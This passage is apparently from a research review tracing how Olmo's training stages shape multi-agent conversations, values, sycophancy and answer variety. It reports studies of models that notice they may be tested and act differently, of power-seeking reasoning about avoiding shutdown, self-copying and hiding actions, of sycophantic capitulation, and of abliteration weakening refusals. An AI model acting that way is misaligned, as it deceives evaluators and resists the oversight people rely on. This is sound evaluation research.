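The researcher suggested that long self-interaction takes a model so far from its usual inputs that the effects of assistant training wear off, and the model then behaves more like a base model, repeating patterns or producing gibberish. Early SFT checkpoints, which have had the least assistant training, did repeat single tokens, and Maiti and colleagues' base models fell into loops in most of their conversations.

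Other results fit this explanation less well. If the loops came from the base model, they should become rarer as SFT moves the model further from its starting point. In the 7B Think model, the compression ratio instead rose from 21.7 at step 1,000 to 39.4 at step 10,000 and 56.9 at step 30,000, before ending at 46.3. In the 32B model, the ratio did not clearly fall during SFT until perhaps the last checkpoint. The content of the loops also doesn't fit a simple return to the base model. SFT trains a model to write offers to support learning, creativity and problem-solving, even if the tendency to repeat them predates SFT.

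The reported Olmo results start at SFT, so they lack a comparison with the base model. Running the base model in the same conversations would show whether it loops as often and on what. A researcher could also score the SFT conversations with the base model. If the SFT model is falling back on base-model behavior, its probabilities for the next message should become more like the base model's as the conversation goes on. The scoring has to stop before the first verbatim repeat, because almost any language model gives a high probability to text that has just been repeated in its context.

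The researcher was cautious about this idea too, and allowed that the endings might only look like base-model behavior.

### Whether Olmo has an attractor state

The researcher also concluded that Olmo, unlike the commercial models, has no clear attractor state. Conversations between copies of Olmo 3.1 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think covered varied subjects, with some loops of farewells. But at RL step 2,300, four of five conversations reached the same ending, which is what "attractor state" normally means.

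Both findings can be true if attractor states differ between checkpoints of the same model family. A tendency toward stillness could have been weak in Olmo 3 Think and strong in Olmo 3.1 Think, which had about three times as many reinforcement learning steps. The write-up's example from "the final released model" complicates this explanation, because it also ends in stillness and the label doesn't make clear which version it was.

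A good follow-up would run 100 conversations on each of the two released Think models, with everyday openings as well as open-ended ones. If stillness is much more common in 3.1, the next step would be to find which rewards produced it. The language model that scored the chat prompts may have given higher scores to a gentle tone. Stillness in the RL-Zero math and code models, which were trained without that scoring, would suggest that something else in reinforcement learning causes it.

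### Agents of unequal power

A larger study found that preference tuning made little difference to how two agents treat each other. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave agents roles of different status, such as principal and teacher or bishop and priest, and had them talk for up to 15 turns. They tested for four effects known from research on people:

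- **Pronouns.** People with more power tend to say "we" more and "I" less.
- **Language coordination.** People adopt their partner's habits of speech, especially when the partner has higher status.
- **Authority bias.** A high-status speaker is more persuasive.
- **Harmful compliance.** People are more likely to carry out a harmful request when it comes from someone above them.

Most of the study compares finished models, but one part compares SFT and DPO versions of Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 32B. Each number below is the high-status speaker's result minus the low-status speaker's, in percentage points. For compliance, the speaker is the agent making the request.

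| | Mistral SFT | Mistral DPO | OLMo 2 SFT | OLMo 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of "I" words | −0.04 | −0.09 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Use of "we" words | +0.12 | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| Success at persuasion | +3.4 | +3.8 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| Obtaining harmful compliance | +3.6 | +3.4 | +1.4 | +0.6 |

None of the differences between SFT and DPO was statistically significant. Vijjini and colleagues note that the pronoun effect strengthened mildly after DPO, but this holds only for "I" words. In Mistral, the gap in "we" words shrank. In OLMo 2, both gaps went from the opposite of the human pattern to a weak version of it. The changes are also tiny, about one word in 600.

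Some changes between training stages may be larger than they appear. In OLMo 2, high-status agents coordinated with their partners on an average of 6.1 of 8 speech features after SFT and 4.8 after DPO, a bigger shift than "similar across stages" suggests. Harmful compliance is too rare for small studies to measure well. OLMo 2's SFT version complied with 5.6 percent of requests from low-status agents and 7.0 percent from high-status ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size, a study would need about 4,700 independent conversations in each condition, and it would need more to detect a change in that difference between stages. GPT-5 judged whether each agent had complied, and human annotators disagreed with it in about 20 percent of cases in a sample from three other models.

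Vijjini and colleagues conclude that authority bias and harmful compliance come mainly from pretraining and the conversation itself. Their comparison can't establish this because it includes no base models. An effect equally strong before and after DPO could come from pretraining, midtraining or SFT. Running the same conversations on the OLMo 2 base model would show whether deference to a principal or a bishop exists before assistant training.

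This study and the Olmo self-interaction test seem to disagree about DPO, probably because they measure different things. When an agent has a role, a persona and a task, these guide what it talks about, so a change in its preferred topics has little chance to show. When two copies of a model talk with complete freedom, only their training guides the topic. DPO may therefore change what agents choose to discuss more than how they respond to status. A researcher could test this by running both kinds of conversation on the same SFT and DPO checkpoints.

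### Editing one model in a group of 625

The evidence from larger groups is less direct. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed 625 agents on a grid, each with four neighbors, to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, an agent made one choice that applied to all its neighbors, either green (cooperate) or brown (defect). Two cooperators earned 7 points each, two defectors earned nothing, and when a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing. Agents saw only their neighbors' choices and payoffs from the previous round and never exchanged messages.

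Two of the nine models were "abliterated" versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Abliteration edits a finished model's weights to weaken its tendency to refuse requests. In the same game and on the same grid, cooperation followed systematically different paths in groups of abliterated agents than in groups running the original models.

This shows that changing one model's weights can change the behavior of a large group, an assumption behind any comparison of checkpoints. But abliteration is not a training stage, and it doesn't turn a finished model back into its SFT or base version. The edited 70B model's name also indicates that its weights are compressed to about four bits each. If the original ran in a different format, the compression could account for part of the difference.

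Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that agents can resemble people in overall cooperation but differ in individual behavior, which matters for choosing what to measure. They compared their agents with people who had played the same game. Llama 4 agents came closest, cooperating 29 percent of the time on the grid, compared with 37 percent for people. Cooperation in both groups fell early and then leveled off. But individual people varied more than twice as much as individual agents, and the two groups responded differently to their neighbors. For example, after a player on the grid had defected, the relationship between its neighbors' cooperation and its own next choice ran in opposite directions for agents and people.

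Two checkpoints could likewise produce shared tenets equally often for different reasons. Agents at one might repeat whatever the majority says, while agents at the other each arrive at the tenet independently. A researcher can test this by measuring how often an agent affirms a tenet after none, one, two or three of the others have done so. If these rates change from SFT to DPO, DPO has affected how agents influence each other, even if the overall rate of shared tenets stays the same.

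### Comparisons between model families

Many more studies compare finished models from different developers, as Ko and Geiping did. These studies show that the choice of model matters, but they can't show which training stage causes the differences.

Studies of norms have the same limit. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents harvested resources, punished one another and proposed rules for the group. In one comparison, groups running the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 survived significantly longer than groups running any other model. Reinforcement learning could explain the result, but so could any other difference between DeepSeek R1 and those models.

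Even the sampling settings can differ between models. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) tested how norms emerge when agents discuss, contribute to a group and rate one another, using GPT-4o mini and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. It set the repetition penalty, which discourages a model from reusing words, to 1.05 for Llama, 1.08 for Mistral and 1.10 for Qwen. These values may suit the individual models, but they would directly affect the results of a study of shared phrases.

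*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing types of training. It tested instruction-tuned models and reasoning models in Prisoner's Dilemma games, including a society of five agents in which every pair played ten rounds per episode. Between episodes, the agents received anonymous totals of past choices, which gave the group a limited memory. The instruction-tuned models often kept cooperating with partners who exploited them. The reasoning models tended to pursue immediate gains, which undermined cooperation over time.

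However, the instruction-tuned models were Llama and Gemma, and the reasoning models were Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo. No family appears in both groups, so the effect of training type can't be separated from the effect of model family. When Jung and colleagues added a brief reminder to consider total payoff across all rounds, several reasoning models became more cooperative in response to cooperation. Their short-sighted play therefore depended partly on the instructions and was not a fixed result of training.

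One of their reasoning models was Olmo 3 7B Think, whose earlier checkpoints are public. Running the same games on its base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints would show at which stage the preference for immediate gains appears. Adding the Instruct checkpoints would compare the two types of training within one model family, as long as the analysis accounts for Instruct having been trained from the Think SFT checkpoint.

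### From two agents to a society

| Test | Agents interacting | Memory | What differs between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo self-interaction | 2 | The conversation | Training stage |
| Vijjini and colleagues | 2 | The conversation | SFT or DPO, in one part of the study |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | 625 | The previous round | Model family, or an edit to the weights |
| Jung and colleagues | 5 | The current match and anonymous totals | Family and type of training together |

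No test found in searches of arXiv ran many agents with lasting memory on checkpoints from successive training stages. The February researcher built a small Moltbook-style forum where agents running on Claude began discussing consciousness after about 20 turns, but it used a single finished model. Whether the effects of training stage seen in two-agent conversations carry over to a society is untested.

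Results from pairs of agents might not carry over to larger groups or to agents with memory. In a pair, every message answers the only other speaker, so the agents can start a loop by repeating a polite phrase to each other. In a group of eight, seven other messages come between an agent's turns, and any of them could change the subject. But if all eight agents run on the same SFT checkpoint, they may all offer help in the same words, which would make the loop harder to escape. Notes kept in memory might prolong a loop by carrying a phrase into a new conversation, or help end it by reminding an agent that it has already said the same thing many times.

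A modest experiment could begin to settle this. The researcher would run the Instruct SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B in groups of two and groups of eight, with the same openings, and calculate:

change with group size = (DPO − SFT, eight agents) − (DPO − SFT, two agents)

Suppose DPO lowers the share of conversations that end in loops from 80 to 20 percent in pairs, and from 50 to 15 percent in groups of eight. The stage effect is −60 points in pairs and −35 in groups of eight, so the two-agent result would overstate DPO's effect in the larger group by 25 points. The researcher should run the larger groups at two lengths, once with the same total number of messages as the pairs and once with the same number per agent, because 40 messages give each agent 20 turns in a pair but only five in a group of eight. The researcher could also let the agents keep short notes, then clear the transcript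 and start a second conversation. Any phrase that returns more often than it does among agents with blank notes was carried over through the notes.

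## Comparing with stage-by-stage studies of single models

Two-agent tests leave most questions about training stages open, but researchers have given single models thousands of prompts at each stage. A typical study gives a checkpoint one prompt, records the answer and starts again with an empty conversation. These studies show when training changes the traits that contribute to a culture, such as which values a model favors, how varied its ideas are and how easily it gives in when challenged. They don't show how those traits affect a group once agents interact. For example, a model that usually yields to an insistent user might resist three other agents, or yield to them even sooner.

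### Whether SFT or DPO sets a model's values

The two most detailed studies of values seem to disagree. Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models themselves and tested them during training with 550 questions on 11 topics. SFT changed the models' stances quickly. With SFT on WildChat, Llama 3 3B's probability of answering immigration questions neutrally rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed neutrality but raised the probability of supportive answers by 0.15. The shifts reflected the training data, since 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

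Preference tuning on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular collections of preference pairs, then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that preference tuning rarely realigns them. This conclusion fits DPO well, but the other methods less well. For example, SimPO's effect on answers about climate change was about 70 percent as large as the WildChat shift on immigration.

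Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found large changes at both SFT and DPO in Olmo 3 7B Instruct. They used 43,960 queries, each of which forces a choice between two of 265 values, such as trauma responsiveness and goal orientation. For each query, a judge model compared Olmo's answer with 14 sample responses, which ranged from strongly opposing to strongly favoring each value. The value that the answer favored more won the match. A Bradley-Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, turned the wins and losses into a score for each value:

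P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

The ranking changed most at Instruct SFT and DPO, less at Think SFT and least during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changed little because all its rewards were verifiable. That can't be the whole reason, because a language model scored the chat responses at that stage.

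Differences in the preference pairs explain part of the disagreement. If both responses in a pair support immigration but one is better organized, the model learns organization from the pair. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in the two popular collections mostly took similar stances, which they call a low value gap. They then wrote pairs for 9,453 prompts in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive response was preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, compared with 0.02 on UltraFeedback. The new pairs made less difference with the other methods. PPO still had almost no effect, and SimPO raised support by 0.15, compared with 0.18 on ordinary pairs.

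The paired responses in Olmo's preference data probably differ more in stance than those in the collections Bhatia and colleagues measured. Many of Olmo's pairs combine a response from Qwen 3 32B with one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, and these models differ in more than how polished their writing is. But nobody has measured the stances in Olmo's pairs the same way.

Sun and colleagues ran DPO on Olmo's SFT checkpoint with the part of HH-RLHF meant to teach harmlessness. The preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, yet the model's safety-related values fell. Sun and colleagues think this happened because even the preferred responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written on its own. The effect of a preference pair therefore depends on the model's existing behavior as well as on the difference between the two responses.

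DPO also strengthens an existing tendency more easily than it reverses one. In the experiment with opposing stances, pairs that favored the less common stance moved the model only partway toward it. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Olmo on about 16,000 of its own preference pairs, then repeated the training with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. The swapped pairs, which pushed the model further toward caution, changed its values more than the originals did. Liu and colleagues needed a clear majority of opposing examples to bring a strongly partisan model back to an even split with DPO.

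The results are therefore compatible. SFT gives the model its starting values, and DPO can change them if the preferred and rejected responses differ in the values they express.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides evidence that SFT is important in a closed model family. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the resulting models resembled the production models on most safety tests. The comparison can't rule out that later stages had effects that canceled each other out, because it includes no checkpoints between SFT and the finished models.

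### How refusals can look like values

Most of the change in Olmo's measured values at DPO came from the model becoming less likely to refuse requests, which the test couldn't easily separate from a change in values. If a user asks for the full text of a copyrighted novel, the sample response that most favors intellectual property rights is a refusal. For a question about self-harm, the response that most favors trauma responsiveness may also be a refusal. A model that refuses less often will therefore score lower on both values, even if its values haven't changed.

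To check for this, Sun and colleagues gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favorable sample responses that were refusals. Values with high refusal scores tended to move together. They then built a second test with no refusals among the sample responses, using queries that another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not refuse. The changes in value were still related to the refusal scores, but less strongly. Something broader than refusal, such as general caution, may therefore have changed too.

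The same thing may have happened on a smaller scale in the study by Bhatia and colleagues. The responses in WildChat came from a chatbot that often avoided taking sides, which counts as a neutral answer. The probability of a neutral answer then fell by 0.10 to 0.13 on immigration, abortion and climate change after DPO on UltraFeedback. The model may have become more willing to take sides, rather than more attached to one position.

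Refusal also covers more than one behavior. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B Instruct on factual questions, where a refusal can signal missing knowledge. The DPO checkpoint refused more often than the SFT checkpoint and made more claims that the evidence supported. So DPO made the model answer some sensitive requests more often and some factual questions less often.

An SFT agent might respond to a proposed creed by saying that an AI has no beliefs, while a DPO agent might join in. Shared creeds would then become more common after DPO, even if neither checkpoint was more inclined than the other to invent one. Researchers should count refusals and disclaimers at each checkpoint and include some openings that give an agent no reason to decline, such as choosing a name for the group's weekly meeting. If the stage effect is just as large with those openings, refusal is unlikely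 to be the cause.

### Giving in to a challenge

Shared beliefs spread more easily among agents that change their minds under pressure. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer correctly. After the model answered, the user objected in one of 11 ways, some more forceful than others. The researchers counted a switch to a wrong answer as sycophantic agreement.

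Olmo 3 7B Instruct switched 12 percent of the time after SFT and 32 percent after DPO. The rate stayed about the same through RLVR. In Tülu 3 8B, however, the rate fell slightly at DPO.

The models that wrote the preference pairs explain much of the difference. Qwen 3 32B, which wrote the preferred responses in nearly half of Olmo's pairs, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Tülu 3's pairs came from a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues rewrote Tülu 3's pairs with the two Qwen models and repeated DPO, sycophantic agreement more than doubled from its level after SFT. When they instead trained Olmo to prefer the small model's responses to the large one's, its rate of sycophantic agreement fell to 0.6 percent. DPO can therefore greatly increase sycophantic agreement or nearly eliminate it, depending on the preference pairs.

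The result gives a prediction to test. If sycophantic agreement carries over to agent societies, Olmo agents should repeat an inserted tenet more often after DPO, while agents running on the official Tülu 3 checkpoints should not. It may not carry over, because an agent who mentions a ritual is different from a user who demands a correction, and a ritual has no correct answer to defend.

### Variety and a society of copies

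Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied Olmo 3 7B's answers are at each training stage, using 15 tasks that included summaries, code, stories and questions on which people disagree. They defined variety as the average distance in meaning between the 16 answers to each prompt. The figures below are percentages of the base model's variety.

| Lineage | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RLVR | Variety remaining |
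|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | −7 | 93 |

The 38-point loss of variety at Instruct SFT is measured against the base model rather than the checkpoint's parent, Think SFT. Variety was 38 percent of the base model's level at Think SFT and 62 percent at Instruct SFT, so the Instruct SFT stage itself raised variety by 24 points.

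Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different patterns mainly to the training data. Think SFT used two teacher models, which gave it a narrow range of ways to answer, while the wider range of sources in Instruct SFT restored some variety. This helps explain why DPO removed so little variety from Think. If a model already writes nearly the same answer every time, the preferred and rejected responses may both be close to that answer, so training on the contrast changes little. But the Think and Instruct preference pairs also differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the starting point alone.

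RL-Zero kept more variety partly because it changed the base model less. Its models solved 50 to 61 percent of school mathematics problems in one attempt, far fewer than the final Think model. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred those of the final Think and Instruct models more than 97 percent of the time.

Some of the largest losses came on the tasks most relevant to culture. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78 percent of its variety. On story writing, the effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in the final Think and Instruct models. Think's answers to PRISM prompts still often contradicted each other, and did so more than Instruct's, according to a classifier that looks for contradictions. A society of Think agents might therefore sound uniform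 and still disagree, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a range of opinions or mere inconsistency.

Narrower output can make agents agree without influencing one another. Suppose four agents each choose a sacred animal before reading anyone else's choice. If the model picks a lobster 30 percent of the time, at least three of the four agents will pick a lobster in about 8 percent of runs. If training raises that probability to 70 percent, this will happen in about 65 percent of runs. An observer who saw only the finished society might conclude that the agents had influenced one another.

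A researcher can measure this effect by hiding the agents' messages from one another during the first round, so that any agreement in that round comes from the model and the shared prompt. If agreement then grows more among agents who read each other's messages than among agents who reply without seeing them, the extra growth is evidence of influence.

A group of copies may also be poor at correcting mistakes. On school mathematics, taking the most common of the final Think model's 16 answers raised accuracy by only 0.4 points over a single answer, compared with 24 points for the base model. This was partly because Think had few errors left to correct, but its answers also tended to repeat one another. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, every model's majority answer was less accurate than a single answer. Those answers came from separate attempts, without discussion.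 Agents that can read each other's reasoning might catch more errors, or they might take the repetition as confirmation.

### Agents that suspect a test

A model's reasoning sometimes mentions that the prompt may be a test. In June 2026, two researchers traced this behavior through the training checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B Think. They used 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, most of them harmful requests or attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Each checkpoint answered every prompt eight times, and a judge model flagged any reasoning that mentioned being tested.

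At the end of pretraining, about 1.2 percent of the readable reasoning mentioned a test. The rate was high throughout SFT, whose training examples contain such remarks, and fell sharply at DPO. It rose again during RLVR, by about 1.5 times on average between steps 50 and 2,300. The rate at least doubled on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts, but remained lower there than on the other benchmarks.

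The habit may begin before SFT. A reader pointed out that in another of the study's charts, the base model, from which SFT starts, mentioned tests about 15 percent of the time. In a rerun that included the checkpoints after midtraining and long-context extension, most of the jump occurred during the extension. These early figures are uncertain because base models had to answer in a format meant for Think models. Still, a researcher who treated the end of pretraining and the base model as the same checkpoint would attribute too much of the change to SFT.

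*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports much lower rates and no clear drop at DPO. The researchers sampled three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. The table shows the percentage of answers with any sign that the model suspected it was being tested.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
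| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

After SFT, nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous. Both studies found that mentions of tests are more common after SFT than before, and that they rise during RLVR in the 32B model. Their results for DPO at that size differ, perhaps because of the prompts. An obvious attempt to get around safety rules gives a model a reason to mention a test of those rules, while a question about honesty may not. Heidari and colleagues also told their judge to choose the lower score when in doubt.

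A model may process test prompts differently from ordinary chats even when its answers don't mention a test. Heidari and colleagues separated the two kinds of prompt using the base model's internal activity, although this signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The separation could also reflect other differences between the prompts, such as their subjects.

This matters for agent societies because a forum with four nameless members and no apparent purpose looks like an experiment. An agent that suspects a simulation might behave more cautiously, or try to do what it thinks the researcher wants. In the June study, answers that mentioned a test were modestly more likely to be refusals than other answers to the same question, though the difference varied a lot between checkpoints. The idea can also spread in a society, because if one agent writes that the forum may be a simulation,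 the others will read it. A shared belief about hidden observers could then start to look like a religion.

A researcher should therefore search both the messages and the saved reasoning for mentions of tests and simulations, and report how common they are at each checkpoint. Deleting the affected runs could distort the comparison, as it could with runs that break down. It is better to repeat the comparison in a more realistic setting, such as a gardening forum with ordinary user names and a few old threads. If a ritual appears at the same stage in both settings, it is less likely to be explained by agents suspecting a test.

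### A change that reverses within one stage

Comparing only the checkpoints at the end of each stage can miss a behavior that rises and then falls within a stage. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think on 76 tasks about behavior such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding its actions. A judge model classified each response by whether it expressed this kind of power-seeking reasoning.

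| Checkpoint | Responses with power-seeking reasoning |
|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% |
| DPO | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Someone who compared only the DPO model with the final model would conclude that reinforcement learning reduces such reasoning, but if they had stopped at step 200, they might have concluded that it increases it.

The overall fall is better supported than the early rise. Between SFT and the final model, power-seeking reasoning disappeared from 13 tasks and appeared in only 3 (p ≈ 0.02). Between SFT and DPO, it appeared in 18 tasks and disappeared from 8 (p ≈ 0.08). The height of the peak is also uncertain, because two judge models agreed on only 55 percent of the responses at step 200, compared with 88 percent for the final model.

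The length limit could also have affected the result. Alparslan and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, and Think models often reason for longer than that. If later checkpoints more often reached the limit before answering, the cutoff would explain part of the decline. A rerun with a higher limit would show whether it does.

Studies of agent societies should therefore include some checkpoints from within RLVR, especially if the societies look similar at the start and end of the stage. Otherwise, researchers would miss a ritual that appeared at step 200 and vanished by the final step.

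### Behaviors that hardly change after SFT

Some behaviors change little in the later training stages. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked models to make risky choices, such as between an 80 percent chance of $5,000 and a certain $3,500. Olmo's Think models usually chose the option with the higher average payout, while the Instruct models were less consistent. The researchers found no systematic effect of DPO or RLVR in either lineage. They suggest that the difference between the lineages comes from SFT, which would mean that Instruct SFT partly reversed the effect of Think SFT.

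The result is clearest when the prompt states the odds. In another version of the test, the prompt listed only past payoffs for each option, and a fitted measure of how firmly the 7B Think model chose between gains rose from 22 after SFT to 1,000, the highest value allowed, after DPO. The fit for the SFT checkpoint was poor, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but this result is not good evidence that DPO had no effect. The whole test also uses only three pairs of options, presented in different ways.

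*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that Olmo 3 barely distinguished sources with fabricated statistics from sources with sound ones, whether after SFT, DPO or RLVR. Its score was 0.02 after SFT and DPO and 0.06 after the longest RLVR run, where 0 means no distinction. Its score for spotting incoherent descriptions of a study's methods rose more, from 0.44 after SFT to 0.61. Agents at any of these stages might therefore accept a tenet backed by an invented statistic, although the test didn't involve agents persuading one another.

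### No stage explains everything

| Behavior | Model | Stage of the main change | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers on immigration | Llama 3 3B | SFT on WildChat | Probability up by 0.38 |
| Ranking of 265 values | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Instruct SFT and DPO | Safety-related values rise, then fall |
| Variety of answers | Olmo 3 7B Think | Think SFT | Down 62% from base |
| Variety of answers | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Instruct SFT and DPO | Up 24 points from Think SFT, then down 23 |
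| Giving in to a challenge | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | DPO | 12% to 32% |
| Giving in to a challenge | Tülu 3 8B | None large | Slight fall at DPO |
| Mentioning a test, safety prompts | Olmo 3 32B Think | Several | High in SFT, cut at DPO, up about 1.5 times in RLVR |
| Mentioning a test, honesty prompts | Olmo 3 32B Think | SFT and RLVR | 0.9% to 3.4%, then 3.8% to 6.1% |
| Power-seeking reasoning | Olmo 3 7B Think | Within RLVR | 46% at step 200, 12% at the end |
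| Risky choices with stated odds | Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | None after SFT | No systematic change |
| Spotting fabricated statistics | Olmo 3 | None after SFT | 0.02 to 0.06 |

No stage is responsible for all of these behaviors, and the same stage can have opposite effects in different models. DPO made Olmo more likely to give in to a challenge but had little effect on Tülu 3, and SFT reduced variety in Think but restored some of it in Instruct. A researcher who finds that DPO introduces a creed in one society should therefore measure the group's rituals and habits of speech separately rather than assume that DPO introduces them too.

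## Tracing a change to its training data

Suppose societies of Olmo 3 Instruct agents first share a creed at the DPO stage. The cause could be any of about 260,000 preference pairs, a tendency of the models that generated them, or the training method itself. To narrow this down, researchers can search the data for the agents' words, compare the training responses that different stages used for the same prompts, or predict from the data what a model will learn. These methods only identify possible causes. To test one, a researcher has to change the data and train again.

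### Searching for the agents' words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo 2 model's training data in about 4.5 seconds. It relies on an index of every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows. Looking up a phrase works much like finding a word in a dictionary, because the longest match is always next to the place where the phrase would go. For each message, the tool does the following:

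1. Find every stretch of text that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens in the message. These are usually long or contain rare words.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch, at random if there are more.
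4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the whole message.

A match doesn't show that the document influenced the model, as Liu and colleagues warn. In one of their examples, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in Hobbit fan fiction. The model might have learned the phrase there, learned it from another text about Hobbits, or put five common words together by itself.

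The results will also come mostly from pretraining. The data for SFT, DPO and RLVR make up about 0.03 percent of the tokens, so if a phrase is common in every stage, ten random documents will almost never include one from DPO. To investigate a DPO effect, a researcher should index the preference data separately and count the preferred and rejected responses containing it. If the phrase is equally common in both, DPO has little reason to make it more likely.

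Failing to find a match is also weak evidence that the source is missing from the training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match and left short fragments that many documents shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a method that tolerates such changes. A creed is even harder to trace this way, because a model can restate an idea without reusing any of the words.

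### Habits of the teacher models

Researchers can look for a theme instead of exact words by comparing the responses to the same prompts in different datasets. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) did this in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* for remarks about being tested, which were common during SFT and fell sharply at DPO. They found 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data for Olmo 3 Think.

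| Responses to the shared prompts | Teacher model | Share that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| SFT examples | DeepSeek R1 | 21% |
| Preferred in DPO | Qwen 3 32B | 8% |
| Rejected in DPO | Qwen 3 0.6B | 1.6% |

The prompts are identical, so the differences come from the models that wrote the responses. If an Olmo agent suspects it is being tested, performs a ritual or adopts a solemn tone after SFT, it may have learned to do so from DeepSeek R1's responses. One way to check is to run the society on the teacher model, since the weights of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 32B are public. If the teacher's agents share the creed and Olmo's base-model agents don't, Olmo probably learned it during SFT.

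The figures for DPO are harder to explain. Remarks about tests became rarer, although the preferred responses contain more of them than the rejected ones, which should have made them more common. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that this happened because most of the preferred responses contain no such remarks, and as a group they contain far fewer than the SFT examples. This is plausible if DPO moved the model toward Qwen's general way of reasoning, but they didn't test it by retraining. They also took the responses from the datasets for the 7B model but measured behavior in the 32B model.

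Preference pairs from only two models may teach other unintended lessons. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared such pairs with pairs from a larger pool of models and a judge, using OLMo 2 1B. Training on the two-model pairs made the trained model better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, but its performance did not improve to match. The paper attributes this to consistent differences between the two source models that are unrelated to quality. Olmo 3 gives in to challenges more readily after DPO, which is likely an example of such an unintended lesson.

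### Predicting a change from the data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* ranks preference pairs by how closely they resemble an observed change in behavior. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Its researchers had noticed that OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT but complied after DPO if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Their method has five steps:

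1. Collect prompts to which the SFT and DPO checkpoints respond differently. Goodfire used 150.
2. Have the SFT checkpoint read both responses, and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. Average them over each response and subtract the SFT response's average from the DPO response's.
3. Average these differences over all the prompts. The result is a single list of numbers that represents the change in behavior.
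4. Make the same subtraction for every training pair, preferred minus rejected, again with activations from the SFT checkpoint.
5. Score each pair by the cosine similarity between its difference and the one from step 3. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and −1 means opposite.

The five highest-ranked pairs scored between 0.57 and 0.59. In each, the preferred response complied with a request for explicit or insulting content and the rejected response refused. Scoring the whole dataset of about 378,000 pairs took 12 GPU-hours and cost about $30. A researcher could trace a creed by giving the SFT and DPO checkpoints the same forum transcript and using the messages they write next in place of the responses.

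Sun and colleagues used activation differences to predict how training would change a model's values. For each of their 265 values, they calculated a direction from sample responses that favored or opposed it. They then measured how far the activation differences between preferred and rejected responses pointed in each direction on average, and ranked the values by the result. For Olmo's DPO stage, the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.741, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Using only 1 percent of the data gave similar predictions, so the signal was probably spread across the dataset rather than concentrated in a few pairs.

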